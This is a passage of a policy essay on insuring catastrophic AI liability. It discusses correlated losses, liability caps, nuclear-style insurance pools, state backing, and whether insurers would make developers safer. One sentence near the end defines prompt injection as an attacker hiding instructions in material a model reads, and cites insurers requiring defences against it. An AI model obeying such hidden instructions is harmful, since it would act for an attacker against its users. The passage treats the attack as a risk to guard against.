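An operator with €200,000 in assets could perhaps pay the premium in the first row but hardly the one in the last, even though its own chance of causing an accident is the same in every row. Spreading customers across four models helps, as long as the models do not share a weakness. The Parliament's €2 million cap would not help, because it would apply to each operator separately.

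Claims could be this large even if most of the risk were not shared. If the common fault accounted for only a tenth of each operator's 1% chance, it would add just €2 million to expected yearly claims but would still cost €2 billion when it occurred.

The insurance industry has survived losses of this size before. Trout reports that the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion. Yet cyber insurers in the United States paid out only 32.4% of their premium income that year, less than in the years before. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 cost between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports showed no substantial rise in premiums. An industry that shares losses through reinsurance can therefore survive a year with €2 billion in losses, which would ruin a single small insurer. But cyber insurers protected themselves with exclusions and low limits for catastrophes, so their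 customers and the public carried part of the risk.

### Caps, pools and the state

Proposals for insuring the largest AI risks borrow heavily from nuclear power. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models should be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a cap, and have to insure against that liability. Victims could sue only the developer. Insurers would then know who might have to pay and how much, and would not have to set money aside for several defendants over one accident.

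It is difficult to decide where to set the cap. Trout thought that raising it far beyond about $200 billion would not make developers more careful, but he later estimated that insurers could cover only about $20 billion. A cap that insurers could cover would therefore have the usual drawbacks of a cap, while one near $200 billion would leave most of the liability uninsured.

A pool could increase the supply of cover. American nuclear insurers combined their capacity in American Nuclear Insurers, and power companies later formed a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. In his 2025 article, Trout recommends similar arrangements for a narrow duty to insure on a few leading developers, who would need at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. From conversations with insurers, he concludes that a few might sell cover of up to a few hundred million dollars for 6% to 10% of the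 limit a year, but that supply would probably fail much beyond $500 million. He would encourage developers to form a mutual and threaten to make insurers form a pool if they did not.

This duty differs from the one the Expert Group had in mind. Trout thinks that companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet could pay $20 billion from their own resources, so the usual worry about insolvency hardly applies to them. He wants them to insure because competition and overconfidence may lead them to neglect safety, and he would not let them use an insurer they own. Faure and Li, who are mainly concerned with whether the liable party can pay, would accept such an insurer if the assets were sufficient.

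The state is the remaining option for losses beyond what a pool can pay. Under the Paris Convention on nuclear liability, private insurance provides at least €700 million, national funds at least €500 million and the member countries jointly at least €300 million, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). If each layer paid only its minimum, the €2 billion fault in the illustration would still leave €500 million uncovered. CSIS wants the US Congress to prepare a layered scheme for AI catastrophes, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which combined compulsory nuclear insurance with government support.

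The comparison with civil nuclear power has limits, because a reactor stays in one place and people generally know when it has had an accident. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover each kind should require. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) defends the comparison on the grounds that both technologies could cause more harm than ordinary compensation can handle, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes are less clear.

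State backing may also be hard to end. Trout notes that American Nuclear Insurers has not substantially increased its maximum cover in real terms since 1957, even though the business has been profitable. If the state charges nothing for the risk it takes on, taxpayers subsidise developers, who then have less incentive to prevent a catastrophe. Trout has suggested that governments charge premiums based on risk, but it is unclear how they would calculate these premiums if insurers cannot.

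### Would insurers make AI safer?

Cyber insurance gives reason to doubt that insurers will make their customers more careful, as several of these proposals assume. The leading sceptics are Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. As Trout summarises their case, cyber insurers have struggled to judge each customer's safety and have based premiums largely on cruder facts such as its size and industry. AI insurers would probably do the same. CSIS, which is much more hopeful about insurance, agrees that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify customers' security.

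Insurers can, however, require a precaution without being able to measure a customer's overall risk. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code sent to a phone, standard. For AI, Trout suggests requiring defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. He adds that even crude premiums rise with the scale of a business, so they discourage companies from deploying risky systems too widely. This helps, but less than making each system safer would.

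Independent inspection could help insurers tell careful developers from careless ones. Some American proposals would let developers choose and pay the organisations that certify them, which rewards lenient inspectors. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) recommends compulsory insurance as a remedy. An insurer that must pay for accidents has a reason to want strict inspections, but only if it covers enough of the harm for an accident to cause it a serious loss.
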